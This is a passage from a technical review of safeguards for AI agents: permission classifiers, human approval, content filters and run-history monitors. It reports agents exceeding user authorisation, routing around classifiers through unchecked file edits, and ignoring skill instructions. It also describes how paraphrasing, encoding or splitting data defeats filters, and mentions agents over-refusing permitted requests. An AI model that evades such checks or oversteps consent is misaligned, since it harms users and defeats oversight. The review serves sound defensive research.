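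If retries were independent, a 17% miss rate would give an agent a 43% chance of getting an action past the classifier within three attempts, before Claude Code asked the user. The true figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to give similar actions the same verdict and the agent is instructed not to work around a block.

Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be false because harmless calls are so common. If 10 of 10,000 calls were dangerous, the classifier would block about 8 of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false blocks alone could produce that figure if a typical session contained 26 harmless calls. False blocks do little damage as long as the agent can find another way to do the task.

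### Tests of auto mode by other researchers

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests that left the agent to work out exactly what the user had authorised. The requests were to cancel computing jobs, delete old code branches, restart services or remove stored files. Each had a fixed list of permitted targets, with similarly named forbidden ones nearby.

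The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond its authority, and 115 of them (81.0%) went through, partly because the classifier didn't check every action. Of all 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits that the classifier never received. For example, when the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs. Anthropic exempts such edits because developers can review and reverse them later, but that is less true if other software acts on the file immediately.

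Of the 160 actions the classifier did receive, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases near the limit of what the user had authorised. They also ran the test in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. Still, the result fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier has most difficulty judging how far the user's consent extends.

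Some of Anthropic's changes followed a two-week test in which Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

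Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. Willison (2026) welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation. The test shows little about what auto mode adds, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models without it. The effect of review is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without review and 5.83% when a second model reviewed its actions.

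That reviewer, Auto-review in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, has a narrower job than Anthropic's classifier. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, and the reviewer decides only whether it may act outside it (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). OpenAI describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the reviewer takes over decisions that already needed approval. The sandbox limits the damage regardless of the reviewer's mistakes, but the reviewer doesn't check harmful actions inside the sandbox, such as deleting the project's own source code.

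### Commands that hide their effects

Even a guardrail that receives every command may lack the information needed to judge it. The same command, `make clean`, can delete only temporary files in one project and the source code as well in another, because each project's Makefile specifies what the command deletes.

Wu and colleagues tested this problem with 102 tasks that used a destructive tool. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They compared reviewers that work from text, including three models trained or adapted as guards, a rule-based checker and auto mode. Depending on the reviewer, 62.7% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no reviewer.

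One of the guard models, TS-Guard, blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless command in 8.8% of the twins. Its miss rate (91.2%) and false-block rate (8.8%) therefore sum to 100%, as expected from the same-view argument when a check receives no information that distinguishes the two commands.

Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs each command first in a closed container without network access. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted, and gives a second model a short report. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the earlier state. The table shows results for the same reviewing model, with the full conversation and different evidence about the command:

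| Evidence about the command's effects | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The model's own prediction | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| A report of what happened | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the reviewer reduced harm mainly by blocking many harmless commands as well. The report let it distinguish the two.

Caper's creators ran this comparison, and ran each task only once. They also used a different model as auto mode's classifier from the one Anthropic uses, so the auto mode results may not match the real product. Their tests included no attacker who knew about Caper, such as one whose tool does no harm in the container and does its damage later. Trial runs also wouldn't enforce the office rule, because the call already makes the final email's effect clear and the reviewer would still lack the earlier part of the run.

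Giving a reviewer more text doesn't always help. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper's reviewer the report and the command but not the conversation, harm fell from 7.8% to 1.0% and false blocks fell from 1.0% to zero. Anthropic's classifier also did worse when it was given the agent's explanations and tool results. Ray's theorem that more information never worsens the trade-off holds for the best possible decision rule, but a language model may use extra text badly.

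Other evaluations find the same weakness. *ToolSafe* (2026), which introduced TS-Guard, reports that most guard models recognise dangerous calls when the user's request is malicious but do worse under prompt injection. Many also flag harmless calls once the conversation contains an injection. *StepGuard* analyses all 575 errors that its guard model made on fixed test sets. Of the 307 false blocks, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, and in another 25.7% the agent had met something suspicious but handled it safely. The 268 misses were more varied, and catching them typically required the guard to connect the user's intent, the authorisation and the consequences over several steps.

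### People as reviewers

A person can understand a situation in ways that no rule captures, so asking for human approval before risky actions makes sense. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though that rate alone doesn't prove they are careless.

Anthropic's August 2026 study is more direct evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise without telling them what the study measured. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not actually run. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

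The results also show approval fatigue, people's tendency to stop reading approval requests after seeing many of them. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product when it wanted to make that product the default. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not damage their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier does worst when the limits of the user's consent are unclear. The study is good evidence that people who face a stream of routine prompts miss obvious dangers, but it doesn't show that the classifier would do better than a careful expert who reviews a few important actions.

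People seem to review more critically when the question is more substantial. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Too many prompts can lead users to switch the check off, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. An organisation therefore does better to ask for approval rarely and to give the reviewer the relevant facts.

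A human reviewer is also limited by what the approval request shows. If the request in run B shows only the client's address and a harmless-looking summary, the manager may not realise that the summary comes from a restricted file. Kaptein and colleagues add that the steps leading to an approval request may each look innocent, and that the run may already contain a violation by the time the agent asks for approval.

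### Where guardrails are enough

Rules and validators are enough on their own when the call contains everything the rule depends on and every route to the action passes through the check. An organisation can use them to cap each refund or block email to private addresses. Under these conditions, they are as reliable as access control and can be more precise, because they check the details of the call.

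A second model is enough when occasional misses are acceptable and the alternative is no review, or review by someone who approves almost everything. One example is a coding agent working on a backed-up project in an isolated environment. The classifier stops most dangerous commands, the backup can reverse much of the damage from those it misses, and isolation limits the rest. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended isolated environments for this reason, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If a single violation would be unacceptable, a miss rate of about 9% for overeager actions, the lower end of the interval, is still far too high.

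An organisation can test whether a guardrail has the information it needs before relying on it. It can write pairs of cases that differ only in the fact that makes the action forbidden, as Wu and colleagues did, and count how often the guardrail blocks each case. If the guardrail blocks both equally often, a stricter setting will only stop more legitimate work along with the violations.

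## What can a content filter see, and what escapes it?

A content filter can enforce a rule only if violations show in the text it checks, and often they do. For example, an outgoing email that contains a customer's card number breaks most companies' rules, regardless of what the agent did earlier in the run.

### Patterns and checksums

The simplest filters search for text with a fixed shape. Most payment card numbers have 16 digits, so a pattern matcher can find every string of 16 digits, but many of these will be order or tracking numbers. Card numbers also satisfy an arithmetic test, the Luhn check, which lets software discard most of the others:

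1. Going from right to left, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit is more than 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

Programmers use the number 4111 1111 1111 1111 for testing. Doubling the 4 and seven of the 1s gives 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes. Changing any single digit would make it fail. Sixteen random digits pass about one time in ten, so the check removes about 90% of chance matches.

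Names and addresses can't be checked by arithmetic in this way, so companies often combine patterns with trained models that recognise names and other sensitive text, as *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open model of this kind. It labels each token as ordinary text or as part of one of eight kinds of data, such as a private person's name, an account number or a password. Other software then masks or replaces the sensitive text, or sends it to a reviewer.

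An organisation can set the model to mark more or less text, but has to retrain it to change what counts as personal data. The model may miss uncommon names and credentials in unfamiliar formats, and may mark public figures or sample passwords that need no protection. De Bourcy and colleagues warn against treating the model as a guarantee of anonymity or legal compliance.

### Labels and fingerprints

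Data-loss prevention software looks for confidential data leaving an organisation. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a layer of this kind between a payments company's applications and outside AI models. Depending on the application, the layer blocks a request that contains sensitive data, masks the sensitive parts, or swaps them for realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the reply. If a check can't finish, the request isn't sent. Detection is more accurate for some kinds of data than for others, so the paper claims only that the layer reduces exposure.

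A summary of the deal file is harder for a filter to catch, because it may contain no card numbers, passwords or private names. The filter then needs some other sign that the text is confidential.

One such sign is a label. If the document system marks the deal file "restricted", a filter can refuse any email with that file attached. This works as long as the label is correct and the agent sends the file whole. But an agent usually writes new text from what it has read, and the new text has no label. It would help to track the sensitivity of what the agent has read, as Kaptein and colleagues recommend, but this requires a record of the run.

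A filter can use fingerprints to recognise copied text that has no label. The software takes every sequence of, say, five consecutive words in the deal file, converts each into a short number and stores the numbers. It converts each outgoing email in the same way and counts the matches. A 30-word sentence contains 26 such sequences. If the agent copies the sentence but changes one word, at most five sequences change and at least 21 still match. If the agent paraphrases the sentence, there may be no matches.

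### Classifiers and thresholds

A classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The organisation chooses a threshold and blocks every text that scores above it. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false blocks.

A classifier can rank texts well and still perform badly at a particular threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the open model Qwen3Guard ranked harmful texts above harmless ones better than its rivals on average, but fell behind on some test sets when it had to classify each text. An organisation therefore has to choose the threshold using its own traffic.

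Many classifiers also have a fixed list of harmful categories, which may not match the organisation's rules. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) points out that the same content can be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform. It presents a model that takes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, instead of relying on fixed categories. The score comes from the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's answer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that also reads a written policy but reasons before it answers. OpenAI recommends it where the quality of the verdict matters more than speed.

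Filters that run while a model is still writing have to judge the answer before it is complete. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a filter that scores the answer after each token. It stops the answer if one score reaches 0.975, which catches short harmful answers, or if two in a row reach 0.70, which catches gradual drift.

An early version of this filter had learned to classify answers mostly by the user's question. In its training data, almost every harmful answer was harmful from the first word, so the question alone was usually enough. Lenin and colleagues discovered the problem by testing the filter on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question. It got both answers right in only 13.9% of pairs. They retrained it on answers written to correct the problem, which removed 38% of the false positives on six standard tests. The finished filter takes 0.37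 milliseconds per token when it checks 64 answers at once on one high-end processor. It doesn't cover tool calls, so an organisation would have to test it separately on the emails an agent sends through a tool.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop users from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the classifiers learn from many examples of forbidden and permitted content, which a language model generates from a written "constitution" describing both. In the 2025 design, one classifier read the user's input and another read the model's output. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%.

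Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that checking inputs and outputs separately let some attackers obtain answers that looked harmless unless read with the question. They therefore first built a single classifier that reads the output together with the input. This took more compute, so they added a lighter first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the stronger classifier.

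In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model already produces internally as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The table compares Anthropic's updated version of the 2025 design with its successors. A serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

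| Design | Added computation (first row = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because breaches were so rare. Attackers found 13 breaches in about 695,000 attempts on the first design and 1 in about 198,000 on the last. If both designs had the same underlying breach rate, a result at least this favourable to the last one would occur about 15% of the time. The designs also guarded different models, which makes their breach rates harder to compare.

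The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system classified real traffic without blocking any of it. The figure includes any genuine attacks, so the false-block rate can't be much higher. The miss rate is harder to state because it depends on how hard attackers try. In one test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, roughly 1.4% got past a probe used alone. The refusal rate is also low partly because few ordinary users ask about anything close to chemical weapons. A filter for confidential business information has to distinguish it from ordinary company email that looks similar.

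### Open guard models

Organisations can also run open models that screen for a wider range of harmful content, but their error rates in published tests are much higher. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces a competing model, tested several of these models on three sets of texts. Each cell gives the false-block rate, then the miss rate.

| Guard model | "Robust-clean" set | "Robust-in" set | "Robust-out" set |
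|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 4 | 7%, 38% | 24%, 16% | 5%, 69% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety | 9%, 10% | 11%, 16% | 0%, 48% |
| NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard | 4%, 26% | 7%, 39% | 0%, 42% |

Typical verdict times ranged from about 55 milliseconds for the second model to 243 for the third. *Exstill* (2026), which also promotes its own guard model, reports false-alarm rates between 6.8% and 29.2% across five models. Llama Guard 4 had the fewest false alarms but was much worse than the leading models at identifying harmful text.

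Test sets like these often include harmless texts on dangerous subjects, so a guard will probably block ordinary email by mistake less often. Some of the recorded errors are also cases where the test's label is disputed. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which reports a false-positive rate of 4.3% for its smaller model, attributes a substantial fraction of apparent failures to such disagreements. The published rates are still useful, but an organisation can't treat them as a forecast for its own agent.

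### Few forbidden messages, many false alarms

Suppose an organisation's agents send 100,000 messages, of which 10 are forbidden, and its filter misses 5% of forbidden messages and wrongly blocks 1% of allowed ones. These error rates are better than most of the results above.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 forbidden messages | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 99,990 allowed messages | about 1,000 | about 98,990 |

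The filter stops 9.5 of the 10 forbidden messages on average, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are real. If a person spends three minutes on each alarm, finding 9 or 10 violations takes about 50 hours, and the reviewer may stop reading carefully long before the end.

Benchmarks tend to hide this problem because they contain a far higher proportion of harmful text than real traffic does. Many report F1, a score that combines the share of harmful texts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With the same error rates, the filter in this example would have an F1 of about 97% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, but about 2% on the organisation's messages.

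For half of the alarms to be real, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. A second, more careful check on the blocked messages can also reduce false alarms. If it clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 50 false alarms and 9 real ones remain. Anthropic's two-stage design works on this principle. Another option is to mask the sensitive words instead of blocking the message, so that a false alarm hides a few words from the recipient and needs no review.

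### When the text doesn't settle the matter

A filter that makes fewer errors on the text still can't enforce the office rule, which allows an email in run A and forbids the identical email in run B. Kaptein and colleagues object that a filter can detect a social security number in an email, but not that the agent wrote the email after reading confidential deal data. Writing the office rule into a model like Shieldstral wouldn't change this, since the model would still have no record of which files the agent had opened.

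Privacy rules often have the same difficulty. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) treats disclosure as appropriate or inappropriate depending on its context. A patient's diagnosis belongs in a letter to her doctor but not in one to her employer, although the sentence may be identical in both. A filter can handle that case if it is also given the recipient's address and rules for who may receive what.

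A filter can also miss violations of rules that do concern content, because the same information can take many forms. An agent can rephrase it, encode it or divide it among several messages that each look harmless. This can happen without anyone intending it. An agent that answers a client's questions over six emails might give one figure from the deal file in each, and a filter that checks each email separately would not detect that the client had received all six.

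Disguising a request to get past a filter also makes the model's answers less accurate, at least for now. Cunningham and colleagues tested how well a model answered difficult science questions under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. They consider the difference between the two worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

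### Theorems about judging meaning

Two theoretical papers examine whether better filters could close these gaps completely. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two results about filters that judge what a text means rather than whether it contains certain words.

The first concerns text that describes a computer program. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines, but they cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice. The theorem also doesn't rule out filters that judge many programs correctly and refuse the rest.

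Their second result applies to texts of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its output that the user asks for.
- A transformed version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can reverse the transformation.
- The filter doesn't know which transformations the recipient can reverse.

Under these assumptions, any acceptable-looking text could be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that must never let a forbidden text through would have to block everything. The same-view argument applies here too, and the fact missing from the filter's view is the recipient's private knowledge.

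The theorem shows only that a filter can't be certain of catching prohibited information when the recipient might know any code. In run B, the client has no secret arrangement with the agent and just reads the email. If the email states the deal price in plain English, the theorem doesn't rule out a filter catching it. Glukhov and colleagues also note that today's models may fail to carry out complicated transformations, though tools that run code make these easier.

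### Theorems about filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different limit. Organisations want a filter to use much less compute than the model it guards, so the model may be able to work out things that the filter can't.

Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The filter may query the model during its training, but has no access to the model's internals when it is in use. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that the sender can create quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computation. Cryptographers widely believe that such puzzles exist,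 but haven't proved it.

Two further theorems cover stronger filters, including ones as powerful as the model, but require the model to share a secret with the attacker or to hold a secret key of its own. Another theorem, about output filters, shows that for any model there is a second model and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. However, the proof constructs both the second model and the standard of harm, and neither the model nor the filter can consult that standard.

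All of these theorems show that some model defeats every filter of a certain kind, but not that the models organisations use do so. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in contrived ways. They reply that weaknesses which first looked artificial have later led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop every attack, but it doesn't support their broader conclusion that safety can't come from filters outside the model, if that means that filters do little good in practice.

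The theorems also do not rule out checks that use the model's internals, such as the probe in Anthropic's newer system. But only whoever runs the model can install such a probe. An organisation that uses a provider's model over the internet usually receives only text, so it depends on the provider for these checks.

### Evidence of where a text came from

Many violations of history-dependent rules still leave traces in the text, such as a quotation or a code name. Organisations can also add traces on purpose. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) proposes hiding markers in documents so that software can recognise a protected document before its content reaches a model. A check at that point could keep the deal file away from the agent. A check on outgoing email could use the markers only if the agent's copy preserved them.

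Suppose 10 of the office agent's 1,000 monthly emails break the rule, and 6 of those 10 copy at least a sentence from a restricted file. A fingerprint filter stops those 6 without needing a record of the agent's run. It can't catch the other 4 without blocking many more legitimate emails, because it has only partial evidence of whether an email breaks the rule.

The filter would also stop run C if the approved email quoted the deal file. A fingerprint shows where the text came from, but not whether a manager has agreed to release it. The organisation can send each flagged email to the manager, who either knows about the approval or can give it then. With only a few flagged emails a month, the manager has time to read them.

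### Where content filters are enough

A content filter is most useful for material that the organisation forbids in any context, such as working passwords in outgoing email, customers' card numbers in chat replies, and abusive language in anything the company publishes. The filter doesn't need the history of the run to apply rules like these.

To enforce a rule, a content filter has to receive every text that could break it, including the inputs of tool calls and the contents of attachments. The organisation must be able to tolerate the filter's misses, which it should measure on its own messages, and the work that false alarms cause. These conditions are easier to meet for passwords in a standard format than for abusive messages, because the filter can recognise such passwords almost exactly. If someone may be trying to disguise the material, the miss rate measured on ordinary traffic is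 no longer reliable.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that an organisation can restrict a model to a set of pre-approved outputs, which a filter can enforce exactly. For example, a customer service agent might choose among 50 standard replies, and the filter would block any other text. No new wording can then reach a customer, although the agent can still send an approved reply to the wrong person.

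## What do checks that remember the run add, and what do they cost?

A history-aware monitor can apply the office rule exactly, because it has a record of what the agent did before proposing the email. In published tests, such monitors stop most violations of the rules written for them, and the check usually takes well under a second. The larger drawbacks are that someone has to write correct rules and keep a trustworthy record of the run, and that some legitimate work is lost.

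### From a proposed call to a decision

A monitor of this kind handles each proposed call in five steps:

1. It intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. It turns the call into an event, a short standard description such as "read restricted file" or "email outsider".
3. It works out what state the run would be in after this event.
4. It evaluates the rule.
5. It allows the call, pauses it for a person, or blocks it. If it blocks the call, it goes back to the earlier state.

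For the office rule, the state is the automaton's single bit, which records whether the agent has read a restricted file since the last approval. The monitor needs facts from other systems to keep this bit correct. When the agent asks to open a file, the monitor looks up the file's label, so it sets the bit in run B but not in run A.

When the agent proposes the email, the monitor compares the recipient's address with the company's own and identifies the recipient as an outsider. It blocks the call in run B but not in run A. In run C, the approval system notifies the monitor that the manager has approved, and the monitor clears the bit before the agent proposes the email. An organisation could also set the monitor to pause the email in run B and request the manager's approval, which would turn run B into run C.

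None of these steps needs a language model, so instructions written in the deal file cannot change the monitor's decision. If an agent requests several calls at once, the monitor can still make a mistake by deciding whether to allow the email before it has recorded that the agent read the file. FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, avoids this by delaying each decision until its record contains every earlier event that could have influenced the action.

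### How monitors state their rules

Most organisations have many such rules, and programming each one separately would be slow and hard to audit. Researchers have therefore designed languages for writing rules about runs.

AgentSpec, one of the earlier systems, uses triggers. A developer names a kind of action, the conditions to check when the agent proposes it, and what to do if a condition fails. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules can require one call to come before or after another. For example, a shop's agent may look up an order only if it has already found the customer's account and that customer owns the order. Agent-C gets the owner's identity from the shop's database because the run may not include it.

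FORGE uses Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. One of its rules is:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

This rule blocks an action `a` if it sends something outside the organisation, untrusted text has influenced it, and it carries sensitive data. Other rules define how these properties spread. An event carries sensitive data if it depends on an earlier event that does, and FORGE treats everything the model writes as dependent on everything in its context. So once the agent has read the deal file, even an email about lunch counts as sensitive. This causes some unnecessary blocks, but it also means an agent can't get past the check by paraphrasing the file.

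FORGE also records dependencies between agents, so a summary of the deal file still counts as sensitive when one agent passes it to another that can email clients.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers six standard forms of rule, such as "this must never happen" and "this must happen only after that". A rule can also require that two steps concern the same object. In one recorded run, an agent working on software for self-driving cars estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to detect moving objects. Every call looked normal, and the agent validated the final output, which passed. But it broke a rule that required it to validate the estimate before using it.

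*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor that turns each rule into an automaton like the one for the office rule. In one example, a rule requires approval before any refund and limits the refund to $42, so the monitor blocks a $50 refund even if the agent has approval. Each rule can also include assumptions about the agent's surroundings, such as that the company's policy service supplies valid authorisations. A report can then show whether the agent broke a rule or a service failed.

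MENTOR, the monitor by Anand and colleagues, also advises the agent on what to do next. In their main example, a travel manual requires the agent to check the distance before it books a trip. If the agent tries to book first, MENTOR blocks the booking and sends back an instruction to check the distance. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so a check for Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. It also stops the agent from finishing while the booking is outstanding, so it can reduce omissions as well as forbidden actions. However, MENTOR uses a language model to turn written tool results into events, and a mistake by that model can lead to a wrong decision.

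### Compliance and finished work

The table shows how often agents broke rules or carried out an attacker's goal, and how many tasks they completed. Each cell gives the figure without the monitor, followed by the figure with it.

| Monitor | Test | Agent's model | Violations or successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | tau-bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6%, 0% | 71.8%, 75.2% |
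| Agent-C | tau-bench | GPT-5 | 16.3%, 0% | 66.1%, 70.6% |
| ContrAgent | SOPBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68%, 2% | 91%, 90% |
| FORGE | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 14.1%, 0.9% | 83.7%, 62.5% |

Agent-C releases only calls that satisfy its formal rules, so a correct implementation should achieve these zeros. They don't show that the formal rules capture everything in the written policy. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, but Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so preventing violations can raise this figure directly. Agent-C also has the model try again after a refused call, and the new call may be the right one.

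SOPBench tests whether agents follow written procedures in seven kinds of customer service. The 68% is high because the unmonitored agent had no procedure in its prompt. When Xiao and colleagues put the procedure in the prompt but used no monitor, the agent carried out only 6% of forbidden requests, but it completed only 64% of permitted ones because it refused too often. The gap between this agent and the monitored one widened as procedures became longer. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18% of permitted requests, while the monitored agent completed at least 77% at every length.

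The monitor's advantage was also larger with a weaker model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent handled 45% of forbidden requests correctly, while the monitored agent still handled 98% correctly. Xiao and Liu are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software, so independent tests would be useful.

FORGE's results on AgentDojo show that a monitor can also prevent an agent from completing many legitimate tasks. With or without the monitor, the agent had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding FORGE's rules about where data came from nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks when no attack was present. A stricter set of rules, which forbids important actions once the agent has read untrusted text, cut successful attacks to 0.6% and completed tasks to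 33.2%. With a much simpler defence, in which a language model uses the user's request to choose which tools to permit, 3.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 73.4% of tasks.

On customer service work, FORGE caused no such loss overall. Palumbo and colleagues added it to agents that already had the policy in their prompts and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on tau2-bench. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The airline gain came from Claude and GPT, while Gemini's score fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. The policy was fixed and detailed, so the researchers could write rules that matched it closely. Rule writers have much less detail to base rules on when an assistant receives varied requests.

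### Detection compared on the same runs

Li and colleagues compared four checks on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. The rules came from the written instructions in agent skills, packages of instructions and tools that an agent can load for a particular kind of task.

| Check | Rule-breaking runs flagged (of 72) | Compliant runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading the whole run | 48 | 5 |
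| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Claude missed a third of the violations even when given the full run, so giving a language model the history doesn't guarantee that it will apply a rule about that history. Progent flagged more than half of the compliant runs because it permits only listed actions, and the skills' instructions rarely list every safe command.

VIGIL's creators made this comparison using runs they selected and labelled themselves, and other tests give different results for the same baseline. When Kamath and colleagues wrote AgentSpec rules for tau-bench, compliance among open models rose from 37.8% to 82.3%. A rule system's performance evidently depends heavily on the rules people write in it.

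In one of VIGIL's three misses, the agent ran a script that wrote an archive and then deleted the original file. The rule required a check between these two steps, but both happened inside a single call, so the monitor had no separate events to evaluate. In one false alarm, the skill's instructions restricted bulk calendar changes, but the language model that translated them into a formal rule left out the word "bulk". The monitor therefore flagged an agent that had moved only one meeting.

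Translation errors like this are a risk for any monitor whose rules come from a manual. Palumbo and colleagues recommend confirming that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement. Anand and colleagues have one model write the rules and another write test runs, then revise the rules and test runs until they agree. They acknowledge that this agreement doesn't prove the rules correct, since both models could misread the manual in the same way.

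Li and colleagues also applied VIGIL to 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them as violations. In one case, the Databricks instructions told the agent to stop if a required program was missing or outdated. The agent's version check didn't confirm a suitable version, but the agent ran the commands anyway.

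VIGIL's 10% false-alarm rate in the main test would be too high for many uses, because most alarms would be false when violations are rare.

### How much delay the check adds

Evaluating a rule takes little time. FORGE's median decision on tau2-bench took less than a millisecond. ContrAgent added about 0.14 seconds to a typical SOPBench task, compared with 1.34 seconds for a second language model that judged every call. VIGIL's solver took 0.27 seconds to check a run. Its language model took another 4 seconds to translate the instructions, but an organisation can do that once for each skill and reuse the result.

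Blocked calls often add more time than the checks, because the agent has to read the refusal and try something else. On AgentDojo, the average run took 5.9 seconds without FORGE and 7.7 seconds with its data-origin rules. On tau2-bench, where FORGE intervened in fewer tasks, total time rose by less than 7%.

### What recorded runs show about general rules

Writing separate rules for every agent takes a lot of work, so a few general rules that worked almost everywhere would help. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by replaying runs that other researchers had recorded. They didn't run any agents, so their results show when a monitor would have raised an alarm, but not how an agent would have responded to a block.

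They wrote five rules, each of which requires approval earlier in the run before a certain kind of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- making a payment or other financial commitment
- sending or sharing information
- operating a device or changing a setting

On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o and no defence, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%; 95% confidence interval 22% to 38%). In 52.4% of the successful attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, it came at that call, which is still early enough for a monitor that blocks calls before they execute.

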